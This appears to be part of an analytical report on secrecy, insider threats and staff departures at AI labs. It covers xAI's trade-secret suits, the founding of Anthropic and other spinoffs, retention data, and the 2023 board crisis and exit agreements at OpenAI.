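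The judge let xAI revise its complaint but dismissed it again on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that a company can ask a new employee about past work without encouraging theft. The rulings did not decide whether individual employees took anything, nor did they resolve xAI's separate suit against an engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) mentions.

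The lawsuits don't show whether xAI's secrecy led to these departures, though the company had one of the lowest scores for transparency. xAI accused its former staff of taking secrets to a rival, and the rulings don't cover why they wanted to leave. Even an unsuccessful suit could make researchers who haven't left yet hesitate to join a competitor. When xAI asked for six months to investigate further, OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

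### When leaks cause secrecy

Organizations often become more secretive after a leak, so secrecy and leaks can rise together even if secrecy doesn't cause leaks. After the soldier Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, President Obama ordered every agency that handled classified information to set up a programme against insider threats. The government issued further rules after Snowden's disclosures. A comparison of agencies in 2009 and 2014 would have shown both tighter rules and a larger leak, but the first big leak came before the rules.

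Snowden's case offers little evidence that the rules caused later leaks. He apparently began copying documents in April 2012, six months after Obama's order, but he said Manning had inspired him, and he complained about surveillance of the public, not about new restrictions on staff.

Leaks can also lead to openness. Herbig describes how American intelligence agencies began a campaign to be more transparent after Snowden's disclosures. Congress ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records, and intelligence officials at an international conference agreed that there should be no secret laws. The same officials called his leak "hugely damaging", so the pressure for tighter security remained.

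Leaks can make an AI developer more secretive, as they did at Meta. In early 2025, according to press reports, the company told staff it would skip questions at company meetings if the answers might cause trouble once they leaked. It also dismissed about 20 people for leaking. Mark Zuckerberg complained that he tried to be open but everything he said got out. Employees who had leaked nothing then heard less from their chief executive. In this way, a leak could begin a cycle of secrecy and distrust.

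American law encourages companies to restrict access, because it protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. If Google let anyone in the company copy its chip designs, it would have a harder time convincing a court that an engineer who took them had stolen a trade secret. Each prosecution or lawsuit therefore gives other labs a reason to restrict access, even if they trust their own staff.

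Concern about insiders can also make labs less open about their security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to tell regulators about their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a public description could help someone get around them. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves most employees and outsiders unable to judge whether the defences are fair or excessive.

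### Fair treatment and grievance

Most insiders who do harm did not join with that intention. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* reports that all but one of the more than 200 known American spies apparently took their jobs without planning to spy. The exception was Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, agree that most known insiders turn after joining, though they warn that the evidence for many personnel security practices is limited. If people turn after they join, how the organization treats them could affect whether they do.

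*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) examines three cases of insiders who deliberately caused harm. All three had felt unsupported by their employer, but only one had poor relations with colleagues. It also reports a survey of insider-threat specialists at 23 organizations. Specialists who thought that staff felt better supported also reported less theft and sabotage involving computers. Fair treatment was also linked to less of both, but more weakly.

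This evidence is weak. One person at each organization estimated both how supported the staff felt and how often they misbehaved, so a specialist with a low opinion of her employer might have rated it poorly on both. Theft could also have led managers to treat staff more harshly. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other organizations, and they did not measure secrecy.

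*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* explains that relying only on rules and monitoring can backfire, because people may react badly when an employer limits their freedom or watches them closely. This can destroy the goodwill that keeps most employees honest. But the article also cites evidence that controls can strengthen employees' relationship with their employer if managers apply them consistently and explain them clearly. An engineer at a lab might accept a locked door if the same rule applies to everyone, including executives, but resent it if her manager opens it for his friends.

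Goodwill also helps catch insiders. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* finds that in most incidents someone had noticed worrying behaviour but either didn't report it or reported it to people who handled it badly. Employees are less likely to report a colleague if they fear retaliation or think the process is unfair. Security measures that make staff distrust their managers could therefore leave a lab less secure, even if the measures don't turn anyone into a spy.

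The article also describes an unwritten bargain in which employees offer effort and loyalty in return for fair treatment, meaningful work and some control over it. If they think their employer has broken it, they may work less, leave or, in extreme cases, do deliberate harm. This suggests that secrecy is most dangerous when it breaks a promise. DeepMind's publication rules may have seemed to break one for researchers who had joined to do open science.

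## Why did people leave AI labs to found new ones?

An apparently broken promise helped cause the best-known split in AI. In early 2018 Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, agreed to stay after Sam Altman assured him that two other executives, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. Amodei soon learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Almost three years later, Amodei left and founded Anthropic with about a dozen colleagues.

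Founders have left the leading labs for many reasons, and the table compares ten of the main spinoffs. In the last column, secrecy counts as a partial cause if founders or reporters have named hidden information, closed research or unreleased models as a reason for leaving. It counts as a symptom if it resulted from the same change of strategy that drove the founder out, and as absent if no public account mentions it.

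| New lab | Parent | Founders' stated reasons | What later accounts add | Parent's secrecy then | Role of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI | Their own vision of safe AI | Fights over power and credit; claims that Altman misled people | Published GPT-3's methods, kept its weights | Partial cause |
| Inflection, 2022 | Google | A personal AI that people could talk to | Frustration that Google would not release its chatbot | Published research, kept chatbots in-house | Partial cause |
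| Mistral, 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta | Open models from a European company | Impatience with bureaucracy | DeepMind becoming closed, Meta open | Partial cause |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | OpenAI | Safety without commercial pressure | Testimony that Altman misled colleagues | High | Partial cause |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | OpenAI | Wider knowledge of how AI works | Testimony about distrust among executives | High | Possible cause |
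| Periodic Labs, 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | AI for physical science | No known quarrel | High | Absent |
| AMI Labs, 2025 | Meta | A different kind of AI model | Clashes over research; anger at a new review of papers | Open, but becoming less so | Symptom |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | Google DeepMind | AI that learns from experience | DeepMind's turn towards products | High | Absent |
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Focus on a single goal | Google tried to keep the founders, then invested | High | Absent |
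| Emulate, 2026 | Google DeepMind | AI that simulates environments | Investors offering up to $700 million | High | Absent |

Secrecy may have contributed to about half of these spinoffs. The founders who left OpenAI accused its leadership of misleading them, while those who left Google and Meta were more concerned about papers or products that the public couldn't see. None of these founders is known to have blamed compartmentalization.

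### The Anthropic split

The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an account that To Vima republished in 2026. They trace the split to a group house in San Francisco, where Amodei lived in 2016 with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropic organization. Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, often visited. He once argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted this was wise, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, therefore favoured more secrecy towards the public than Brockman, with whom he later quarrelled.

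Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and nearly resigned in 2017. Elon Musk, then the lab's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed, and the lab dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 staff. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. Brockman then suggested selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. To Amodei, selling it to Russia and China seemed close to treason. In both cases, he objected to something he had seen or been told about.

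The conflicting promises of 2018 involved concealment, because Amodei had stayed on the basis of one promise without knowing about the other. He also felt left out when Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide and he discovered that Brockman and Altman were about to meet former President Barack Obama.

Most of the fights that followed were about control and credit. Brockman wanted to work on the language models that became the GPT series. Amodei, the research director, opposed this. Daniela, who was helping to lead the project, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman, and Altman gave way. Amodei also complained that Altman played down his role and that Brockman had discussed the company's charter on a podcast despite contributing less to it. In November 2019 Altman agreed to make Amodei vice president of research, with as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return,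 Amodei promised not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in.

A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board criticism of him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela called the executive into the room. The executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her own way, and she rebutted him point by point.

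By the end of the year, a group had formed around Amodei to start a new company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that distinguished market companies like OpenAI, which try to improve the world by selling products, from public good companies, which do safety research and address AI's dangers. He thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

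Klepper and Thompson's model fits this history fairly well. Amodei had a strong view of the right strategy, thought he had too little influence over it, and left when he could not get more. Secrecy could hardly have hidden OpenAI's research from him, because he and his team had produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. Concealment may have mattered more at the end, when Altman came to his house. The obvious way to keep Amodei was to promise him something, but he had reason to doubt Altman's promises.

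According to other reporting, Amodei disliked Altman's lack of openness about OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. He also thought Altman told people what they wanted to hear, and that they discovered the truth too late. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that neither the Microsoft deal nor commercialization was the reason he left. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own with people he trusted. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be sincere and trustworthy. By then he had a competitor to promote, so the 2020 memo, which was about strategy, is better evidence of his motives.

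### What the Musk trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the lab's nonprofit mission. The case reached a federal jury in Oakland in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the three-week trial brought out evidence of distrust and factions among OpenAI's staff and board.

One witness, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, recalled a staff meeting at which Musk said that Tesla would soon compete with the lab for engineers. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Achiam called Musk's hurried approach to powerful AI "reckless", and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy engraved with advice to keep being a jackass for safety. Staff could evidently challenge the lab's most powerful backer to his face, so at that time they were arguing about safety openly.

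Other testimony supports Amodei's complaint about Altman, though it came from people who stayed at OpenAI for years after Amodei left. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had sowed chaos and distrust among senior executives. Parameter reported that Sutskever said he had documented a pattern of misleading behaviour, and that Musk's lawyer also confronted Altman with accusations from Amodei. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) adds that the lawyer used testimony from Helen Toner, the former director.

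Amodei, Murati and Sutskever all now run competitors, which gives them some reason to criticize Altman. Sutskever also had a reason to protect OpenAI, since he valued his stake in it at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Altman told the court that he was completely trustworthy. The jury sided with him on Musk's claims, but it did not decide whether Altman had misled his executives.

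The agreement between these three witnesses is weaker evidence for the claim about secrecy than it may seem, because they were all describing the same chief executive at the same company. Another lab could keep as much from the public as OpenAI does and still have a leader whom senior staff trust.

### The later spinoffs from OpenAI

Sutskever left in May 2024, after supporting the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Verdict attributes his resignation to a disagreement over OpenAI's commercial direction. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, announced that it would have a single product and protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It then adopted some of the strictest secrecy in the industry. So he evidently didn't mind keeping research from the public, even though he objected to what he saw as dishonesty towards colleagues.

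Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, on good terms according to Verdict, and brought about 20 of its former employees into Thinking Machines Lab. When the company launched in February 2025, it complained that knowledge of how to train frontier models was concentrated in the top labs, which limited public discussion of AI, and it promised to publish papers and code. Its complaint is the most direct objection to external confidentiality from any OpenAI spinoff. But a launch announcement also helps recruit researchers who like to publish, and this one doesn't explain why Murati resigned.

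William Fedus, a vice president of research, left OpenAI in March 2025 to found Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk of Google DeepMind. They wanted AI to design experiments that robots would carry out in a laboratory. Fedus announced that OpenAI planned to invest in the company. He had worked under the same secrecy rules as Murati's group and left six months after she did, apparently without a quarrel.

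### Leaving an open lab

Researchers left Google to found companies even when it published openly, which suggests that secrecy isn't the main reason people leave to found labs. Google let eight researchers publish the transformer design in 2017, and all eight had left by 2023, well before DeepMind introduced its embargo on papers. Seven co-founded companies, including Cohere, Character.AI and Sakana AI, and the eighth joined OpenAI. Llion Jones, the last to leave, told Bloomberg that Google had become so bureaucratic that he felt he couldn't get anything done.

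Noam Shazeer, another of the eight, left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot he had built with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas. The two founded Character.AI to offer a chatbot to the public. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said he felt a similar frustration at Google before he started Inflection. Google published much of its research at the time but kept its best chatbots in-house, partly because it worried about what they might output. Shazeer and Suleyman wanted people to use the technology, and would probably have been just as unhappy if Google had published detailed descriptions of the chatbots without releasing them. A lab that now keeps its strongest models in-house may lose similar people, even if it gives its staff full access.

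Openness may also have helped Meta's researchers to leave. Meta's February 2023 paper on its LLaMA language model listed 14 authors. Business Insider found that 11 of them had left by May 2025. Several had joined Mistral, which two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-founded. It is harder to make the same count for a secretive lab, because it publishes fewer papers with short author lists.

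Mistral's third founder, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind. He has said that AI advanced quickly because companies shared their research, and that he regretted the large labs' decision to stop. Mistral responded by releasing the weights of its early models. Of all the founders in the table, Mensch comes closest to having left over external confidentiality, although his two partners came from one of the most open labs in the industry. Kanetkar's *AI labs are fragmenting because of ego clashes and commercial pressures* reports a different explanation from an investor, Samir Kumar, who cited Mistral and another French start-up, H, as examples of what happens when bureaucracy at large companies frustrates researchers.

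Yann LeCun left Meta after clashing with its leaders over the direction of research, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. He had spent 12 years there, founded its research group FAIR, and was a prominent defender of open science. He wanted to work on "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, while Meta was concentrating on language models. His new company, AMI Labs, pursues world models, and Meta said it planned to work with the company.

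But FAIR was becoming less open when he left. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had started requiring an extra review of the group's papers, and that LeCun was upset enough to tell colleagues he might resign as chief scientist. Meta's transparency score fell by almost half that same year. The new review supports the critics, because it came before he left and reportedly contributed to his anger. But it was also part of Meta's effort to catch up with rivals on language models, an effort he opposed for other reasons. He would probably have left even if Meta had let him publish everything, because his research would still have had to compete with language models for money and chips.

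DeepMind's priorities changed in the same way. Nolan found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left by August 2026. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind had moved most of the original team to other projects over the preceding year, many of them related to Gemini. David Silver left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence. He had long argued that AI should learn by trial and error, as his game-playing systems did, but Gemini acquires most of its knowledge in other ways.

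Jeff Dean had an opportunity to complain about secrecy at a Stanford event within a day of his leaving Google, when someone asked what he could do outside the company that he couldn't do inside it. Liu (2026), in *只失业了一秒钟*, reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that Dean instead mentioned focus, since everyone in a small company can work on the same goal, and said that a small team could now rent a great deal of computing power. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reportedly met Dean and his partners several times to persuade them to stay. When he failed, Google invested in their company, Discovery Loop, and agreed to supply it with computing power.

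Founders may be polite about an employer that is funding them. The timing suggests that a change in leadership may also have played a role. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Dean and another founder, Oriol Vinyals, who were the technical leaders of Gemini, left on the day Google gave control of DeepMind to a new executive. Studies of other industries have found more spinoffs after a change of chief executive. But the founders said the idea had come together only weeks earlier, and Constantin found nobody who questioned the choice of the new leader.

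The researchers behind Genie, DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds, have also left to start a company. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that two venture capital firms were leading the investment. Genie's developers had publicly described much of their work, so investors had a fair idea of what they could do.

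### People who left over publishing

A few people have named limits on publishing as a reason for leaving. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI said that it had only expanded the team's scope.

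Cunningham made the complaint as he was leaving, to colleagues who could check it, so it is better evidence than an interview a founder gives years later. It also fits the distinction between blocked safety papers and blocked papers on chip efficiency. His team had presumably expected OpenAI to keep its training methods secret, but they objected when it seemed to hold back findings that mattered to the public and could embarrass the company.

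Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in October 2024. He said he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. Fortune (2024) reported that other OpenAI employees also had trouble over research they wanted to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish work about the risks of artificial general intelligence. Both men also doubted whether OpenAI was ready for the technology it was building.

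None of the three founded a competing lab. Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, as Gizmodo reported. Brundage founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and Kokotajlo set up a group that makes forecasts about AI. Someone who leaves because she can't publish has little reason to start another frontier lab, which would face much the same commercial pressure to keep secrets. She can write more freely at a nonprofit, which doesn't need a billion dollars' worth of chips. This kind of secrecy seems to drive internal critics out of labs without creating new competitors.

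### Founders who left the new labs

The new labs have had trouble keeping their own founders. Thinking Machines lost Andrew Tulloch to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, and at least two more researchers left that week. Lilian Weng, who resigned that summer, was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said being a founder was harming her health, and she soon rejoined OpenAI.

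Concealment played at most a small part in the January departures. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", but told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati only that Monday that he was thinking of leaving. Murati dismissed him and reportedly told her own staff that he had behaved unethically. OpenAI said it did not share that concern. If Simo's account is right, Murati was the one who lacked information, because the talks began without her knowledge.

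Kahn and Goldman (2026) offer more ordinary reasons in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Established companies could pay more cash, offer shares that staff could sell sooner, and provide better access to chips. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told them that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the lack of clarity about the company's products, but said that the problem had since been resolved. Murati may have been hiding her plans, or she may not have settled on any.

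Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Weng had all worked at OpenAI before joining a lab that promised to be more open, and all four returned to OpenAI. They can't have found its secrecy intolerable. If distrust of its leaders had helped drive them out, that distrust had faded or mattered less than what the company now offered.

Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta tried and failed to buy the company. Tulloch's move reportedly followed a similar failed bid for Thinking Machines. Meta used much the same method to recruit from both companies, although Safe Superintelligence was far more closed than Thinking Machines. H, the French start-up, lost three of its five founders within months of launching. They blamed "operational differences", and Verdict suggests that investors had too much control.

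Musk's company xAI has the worst record of keeping its founders. All 11 people who started it with him in 2023 had left by April 2026, according to TensorFeed, a small site that gets some other details about AI start-ups wrong. xAI is also one of the least transparent developers, which fits the critics' argument, but the founders' known reasons for leaving vary. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI, Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, and Greg Yang withdrew because of Lyme disease. Several more left around the time SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and companies in other industries have also had more spinoffs around takeovers. Musk's demanding management is another plausible cause.

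Anthropic's founders, by contrast, all stayed for at least its first five years. They had worked together before and had taken the same side in disputes over strategy, so they probably began with more similar aims than founders who met through a recruiting drive.

### Which labs keep their staff?

Stories about founders cover only a few dozen people. The investment firm SignalFire published a wider comparison in 2025. It measured the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The table lists these rates alongside Stanford's 2023 transparency scores for each company's main model and two later measures of hiring. OODA Loop reported SignalFire's hiring ratios for engineers in 2025, and the other hiring figures are from Zeki.

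| Lab | Transparency score, 2023 | Staff still there after two years | Hires per departure, SignalFire | Hires per departure, Zeki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 80% | 2.7 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 78% | 1.2 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 48 | 67% | 2.2 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 54 | 64% | 2.1 | 3 (2025) |

Among four labs, the less transparent a company was in 2023, the more of its staff stayed. If transparency and retention were unrelated, this exact order would occur by chance one time in 24. But the pattern could easily have other causes. Meta's retention may have been lower because it laid off about 20,000 people across the company in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic's may have been higher because it was young and growing quickly, so its staff had shares that were rising in value.

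The comparison does count against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that more external confidentiality means more departures. It can't show the effect of OpenAI's tents or DeepMind's embargo, because it mostly covers the period before them. Zeki's newer figures do cover the embargo and show DeepMind doing worse, but its figures for Anthropic differ so much from the other firm's that small differences between labs mean little. The two firms may count different jobs or miss different people.

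People who move between labs also strongly favor Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic keeps its training methods secret too, but its researchers seem to have more freedom to publish on safety, and many applicants share its stated mission, so engineers may move there because they trust its leaders. They may equally want to join a fast-growing company before it goes public.

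Recent departures from Apple complicate its reputation for combining secrecy with unity. Axios reported in its article on loyalty that OpenAI now employs over 400 people who used to work at Apple. Apple has sued OpenAI, which it accuses of using Apple's internal code names to draw confidential information out of job candidates. OpenAI is also secretive, which suggests that many of the 400 moved for reasons other than secrecy, such as better pay or the chance to work on AI.

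### Other explanations

Investor money explains the large number of spinoffs after 2022 better than secrecy does. Kanetkar cites PitchBook data showing that start-ups building large AI models raised $22.9 billion in roughly the first ten months of 2024, up from $18.4 billion the year before. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large round in 2021, while Silver raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. In Klepper and Thompson's model, a smaller disagreement is enough to make someone leave when capital is cheaper. Amodei's group left when money was scarcer, which suggests that they had a stronger reason to leave than founders needed in 2026.

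Cheap capital doesn't rule out a role for secrecy, because it could lead a researcher to resign over a small amount of distrust. But it makes that distrust hard to detect, because a senior researcher who can raise hundreds of millions of dollars for an idea may also leave a lab where she is happy.

High pay mostly explains why people move between existing companies. Someone who wants a large and certain income would do better to take Meta's offer than to found a start-up that may fail. Pay therefore explains Gross's move and the losses at Thinking Machines well, but the founding of Anthropic less well. However, some founders can now sell part of their shares early, which makes founding a company less financially risky. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* gives these early sales as one reason AI founders abandon their companies so readily.

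Access to computing power affects whether researchers leave large companies or return to them. Dean could leave Google because he could rent chips, while researchers at smaller labs may go back to large companies to get more of them. Training a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2025, and Axios warned that this would favour established companies. Secrecy makes the choice slightly harder, because researchers whose lab hides its plans for new data centres have to guess how much computing power they would get by staying.

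Disagreement over strategy is the most common explanation in the table. Silver and LeCun doubted that language models were enough, Fedus wanted to do physical science, and Shazeer wanted to release a product. Nathan Benaich, an investor whose firm predicted more such spinoffs in 2024, told Kanetkar that rising researchers often leave when their employer doesn't prioritize their projects. Most of these founders left because they knew their employer's strategy and disagreed with it, so they might have left sooner if their managers had explained it more fully.

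Personal conflict mattered most at OpenAI, where it is hard to separate from concealment. Amodei might have forgiven the conflicting promises if he had got on with Brockman, or tolerated Brockman if he had trusted Altman to keep the two men apart.

Safety concerns helped lead to the founding of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Axios attributes Anthropic's founding to disagreements over safety, including how fast to release powerful models. Both sides had access to GPT-3 and to whatever tests OpenAI had run on it, so internal secrecy didn't keep them from agreeing. They disagreed about how much risk was acceptable and who should decide. Sharing more evidence would have done little to resolve that, though Amodei might have accepted a compromise if he had trusted Altman to honour it.

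## When did hiding things from staff or the board break trust?

In November 2023, almost three years after Amodei left OpenAI, its board fired Altman. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the directors said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", a complaint Amodei would have recognized. The table compares this crisis with four other disputes over hidden information. The people who were kept uninformed did not leave together to found a rival lab in any of them.

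| Case | Hidden information | Kept from | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2022–23 | Missing safety approvals, a test in India, who owned a fund | Directors | Chance remarks and complaints from executives | The board fired Altman; most staff demanded his return |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2019–24 | A threat to cancel leavers' equity | Most current staff | A researcher refused to sign; documents leaked | OpenAI withdrew the threat |
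| Google's Project Maven, 2017–18 | AI work for the US military | Most staff | Internal discussion, then the press | About a dozen people resigned; Google let the contract end |
| Google's Dragonfly, 2017–18 | A censored search engine for China | Most staff | A leak to the press | A few people resigned; Google dropped the project |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from about 2017 | Research results | The public and some colleagues | The institute announced its policy | A former researcher criticized it |

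### What OpenAI's directors did not know

The board's statement gave no examples of what Altman had withheld, but directors later supplied some. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told them in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't mention that Microsoft had tested the model in India before the committee approved it, or that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he didn't benefit from the fund.

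The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that one director learned of the India test when an employee mentioned it in a corridor, and that a second director heard about the fund at a dinner party. People who learn such things by chance are likely to wonder what else they have missed. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, another director, testified at the Musk trial that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

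The best-known example, that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, is one of the weaker ones. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that nobody has published a rule requiring Altman to tell the board in advance. The model behind ChatGPT had also been public since March 2022. But according to Khaleej Times, Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness.

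A claim about a safety review is more serious because it alleges a false statement, not just an omission. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Mira Murati's sworn testimony that Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no.

The directors had weaker evidence for this in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a director, had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He hadn't asked the executive whose legal opinion was in question what he had said, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He still believed Murati, but said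 he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Altman denies that he was dishonest, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's report from the trial (*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, said an outside review had found that the board did not fire him over product safety or the company's finances, according to Slashdot. This is compatible with the directors' account, because they complained about his honesty. The same review found that they had lost trust in him but that his conduct did not require his removal. The trial didn't settle whether Altman was dishonest either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*).

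### Why most staff sided with Altman

Within days, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Taylor later said that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). This is awkward for critics of secrecy because, although OpenAI did briefly split into hostile camps over concealment, nearly all the staff sided with Altman, who was the one accused of it.

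One likely reason is that Altman hadn't hidden these things from employees. Most of them had no dealings with the board and had never relied on the statements in dispute. The secrecy they experienced that weekend came from the directors, who wouldn't explain why they had dismissed a popular chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. In their letter, the employees attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman".

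Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." But the secrecy also kept the directors from finding out how staff would react. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, yet he didn't expect employees to "feel strongly either way". He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

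Murati could have told the staff more. She had supplied much of the evidence, but her signature came first on the letter. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the board. Murati says her concerns were about management, that she wanted Altman to stay, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her colleagues had to choose a side without knowing that one of Altman's closest deputies had called him deceptive.

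Better information might not have changed employees' minds, because they also had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale might not have gone ahead if the company collapsed. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so they risked little by threatening to leave.

Some people signed the letter for reasons other than trust in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever signed to keep the company from being destroyed. The letter is therefore better evidence of employees' wish for OpenAI to survive than of their views on Altman's honesty.

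Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that after the firing, the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. This would have reversed the earlier split between the two companies. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

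Sutskever left OpenAI the following May. Asked under oath why, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He didn't mention Altman's honesty, but when he testified he still owned a large stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI's staff later found that the company had hidden the terms of its exit agreement from them. From 2019, it had required people who left to sign the agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that it existed was a violation, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The agreement therefore also kept its own terms hidden, because people who knew about them couldn't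 warn those still working there. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* puts the number of former employees silenced by the agreement in the hundreds.

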